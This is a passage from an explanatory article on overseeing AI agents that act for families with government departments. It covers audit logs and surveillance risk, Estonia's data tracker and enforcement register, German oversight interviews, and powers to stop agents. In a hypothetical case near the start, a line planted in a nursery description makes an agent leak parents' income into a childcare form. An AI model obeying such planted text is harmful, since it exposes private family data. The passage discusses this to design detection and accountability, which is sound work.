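Logs record what an agent accessed but may not show why. A log's purpose field helps only a little, because the agent's own software may fill it in. A reviewer can confirm that benefit claim 8821 exists, but not that the agent needed the income figure for that claim and nothing else.

Investigators could ask the agent for its reasons, but a language model's explanation may be plausible but wrong. They would learn more by rerunning the same version of the agent on the text it had read. Suppose the agent copies the parents' income into the childcare form in 90 of 100 runs with the nursery's description intact, and in none of 100 runs after investigators delete the planted line from it. That would be strong evidence that the line caused the leak. The supplier would have to keep old versions of the agent available, and someone would have to store everything it read,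 which may include a family's most private records.

Even a perfect explanation of an agent's actions might not reveal a wrong decision. A log of Robodebt's tax queries would have looked normal, because the error was in the calculation. Reviewers would have had to check the decision as well as the access to tax data.

### A log of a person's life

A complete log is also dangerous, because anyone who read every request a family's agent had made could learn when its members had a baby, lost a job, fell ill or separated. SpruceID warns that if agents have to identify their principal with every request, the audit trail becomes a form of surveillance. It recommends selective disclosure, in which the agent proves only what the department needs to know. The municipality could list its available nursery places after learning only that a verified resident had authorised the agent. Selective disclosure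 can't hide everything, though, since the tax authority has to know whose income to look up.

Departments can also keep their logs separate, as Estonia's tracker already does. When someone opens it, the portal retrieves that person's entries from each database and displays them without saving them, as Statsenko explains. There is no central file to steal, although an attacker who got into the person's account could still read the combined list.

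Separate logs give less protection if they all contain the same case number, because anyone who obtains two of them can join them. An independent auditor could instead hold a secret key *k* and give each department a different number:

**department's number = H(k, case, department)**

Here, H is a keyed hash. The numbers look unrelated to anyone without the key, but the auditor can recompute them all when investigating a case. The departments would also have to keep the parent's personal code out of the logs or encrypt it. However, nobody would routinely see a pattern that spans departments, such as an agent that reads hundreds of incomes and never submits a claim.

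Deleting old entries reduces the risk too. The July draft would let Estonians view three years of entries, or fewer if a database's own rules set a shorter period. Sepp and colleagues link the three years to the deadline for claiming compensation from the state.

A log can endanger someone even when only authorized people can read it. If parents are allowed to view their child's entries, a father who isn't supposed to know where the mother lives could see which municipality processed the child's application. The municipality would have to hide that entry from him but not from her, so a tracker needs separate access rules for each parent.

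### Who reviews the agent

Many public bodies are set up to approve a new system once and are much less prepared to monitor it afterwards. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at different German agencies. Data protection and security specialists could veto a project, but they usually became involved only when it started or changed. Some officials scaled down their projects before consulting these specialists. Only one official reported a body with formal authority specifically over AI. The six officials had all taken the same kind of AI course and can't represent German government as a whole, but the process they describe would miss an agent whose behaviour changed after approval.

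Schmitz and colleagues recommend that the staff whose work the agent supports should supervise it day to day, with some central coordination. In the birth example, benefits staff would notice an implausible claim sooner than a software engineer. A central team could compare error rates across departments and agent versions. The interviewees also described staff outside digital units as overworked and short of digital skills. If a benefits office gets thousands of alerts a year and no extra time to review them, its staff may start dismissing them much as tired users approve prompts.

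### Who can stop it

Several parties need the power to stop an agent, each within their own limits. The parent can withdraw the mandate, and each department can refuse further requests. The authorisation server can stop a faulty version for every family by no longer issuing tokens to it. Whoever stops an agent partway through its work also has to hand its unfinished cases to staff. Otherwise, a family might get a name registered but miss the deadline for the benefit.

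Estonia's enforcement register, which authorities use to request data from banks, shows how hard it can be to stop access that officials depend on. ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reports that between January 2024 and February 2025, agencies made tens of thousands of bank inquiries using access they had received automatically because they had used the previous system. According to a bill document from the Riigikogu, the register passed queries on without storing their content, and people could not see who had asked about them. The data tracker therefore couldn't have revealed the problem.

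The Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether the authorities respect the law, raised concerns, and an inspection found that the Financial Intelligence Unit had obtained bank statements without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent (Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026)). Pakosta suspended the unit's access in the summer of 2025, and parliament approved rules for restoring it only in October 2026. The finance minister called the suspension disproportionate. The unit's head, Matis Mäeker, said if criminals had moved money stolen in Finland to an Estonian account, the unit could not have told Finland where it had gone (Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026)).

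The justice ministry then made the tracker a condition of access. In October 2026, it cut off the police and the Internal Security Service because they had missed the deadline to connect. The tax authority and bailiffs had connected in time and kept their access (Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026)). The Internal Security Service replied that the law didn't require the tracker for its security work. It said it had disabled its queries for criminal proceedings and wanted to keep the others (Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026)). Whoever is right about the law, a department that can block one kind of query has a better option than cutting off all access. Similarly, if one version of an agent fills in childcare applications wrongly, the municipality should be able to block that operation without stopping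 the family's benefit claim.

### When every step was permitted

Cases are hardest when nobody broke a rule. In the earlier example, the register lawfully released the mother's secret address, the agent had permission to use it, and the municipality showed the application to both parents as usual. Each department could blame the others. Schmitz and colleagues' interviewees often struggled to decide who was responsible for projects that crossed departments, and agents could make such cases more common.

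The departments could settle this before launch by agreeing that whichever one made the final decision or disclosure answers to the citizen first. Here that is the municipality, which would have to hide the address at once, warn the mother and arrange any compensation. It could then use the linked records to recover part of the cost from the register, for example if the register had failed to mark the address as secret. The municipality may find this unfair, but it can work out which department made the mistake far more easily than the mother can.

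The agreement also has to make someone responsible for preventing similar cases. Disciplining an official would achieve little, because every official followed the rules. The register would have to label protected addresses, and the municipality would have to restrict who can read them. If neither is required to make these changes, the same thing could happen to another family, and the logs would again contain only permitted steps.
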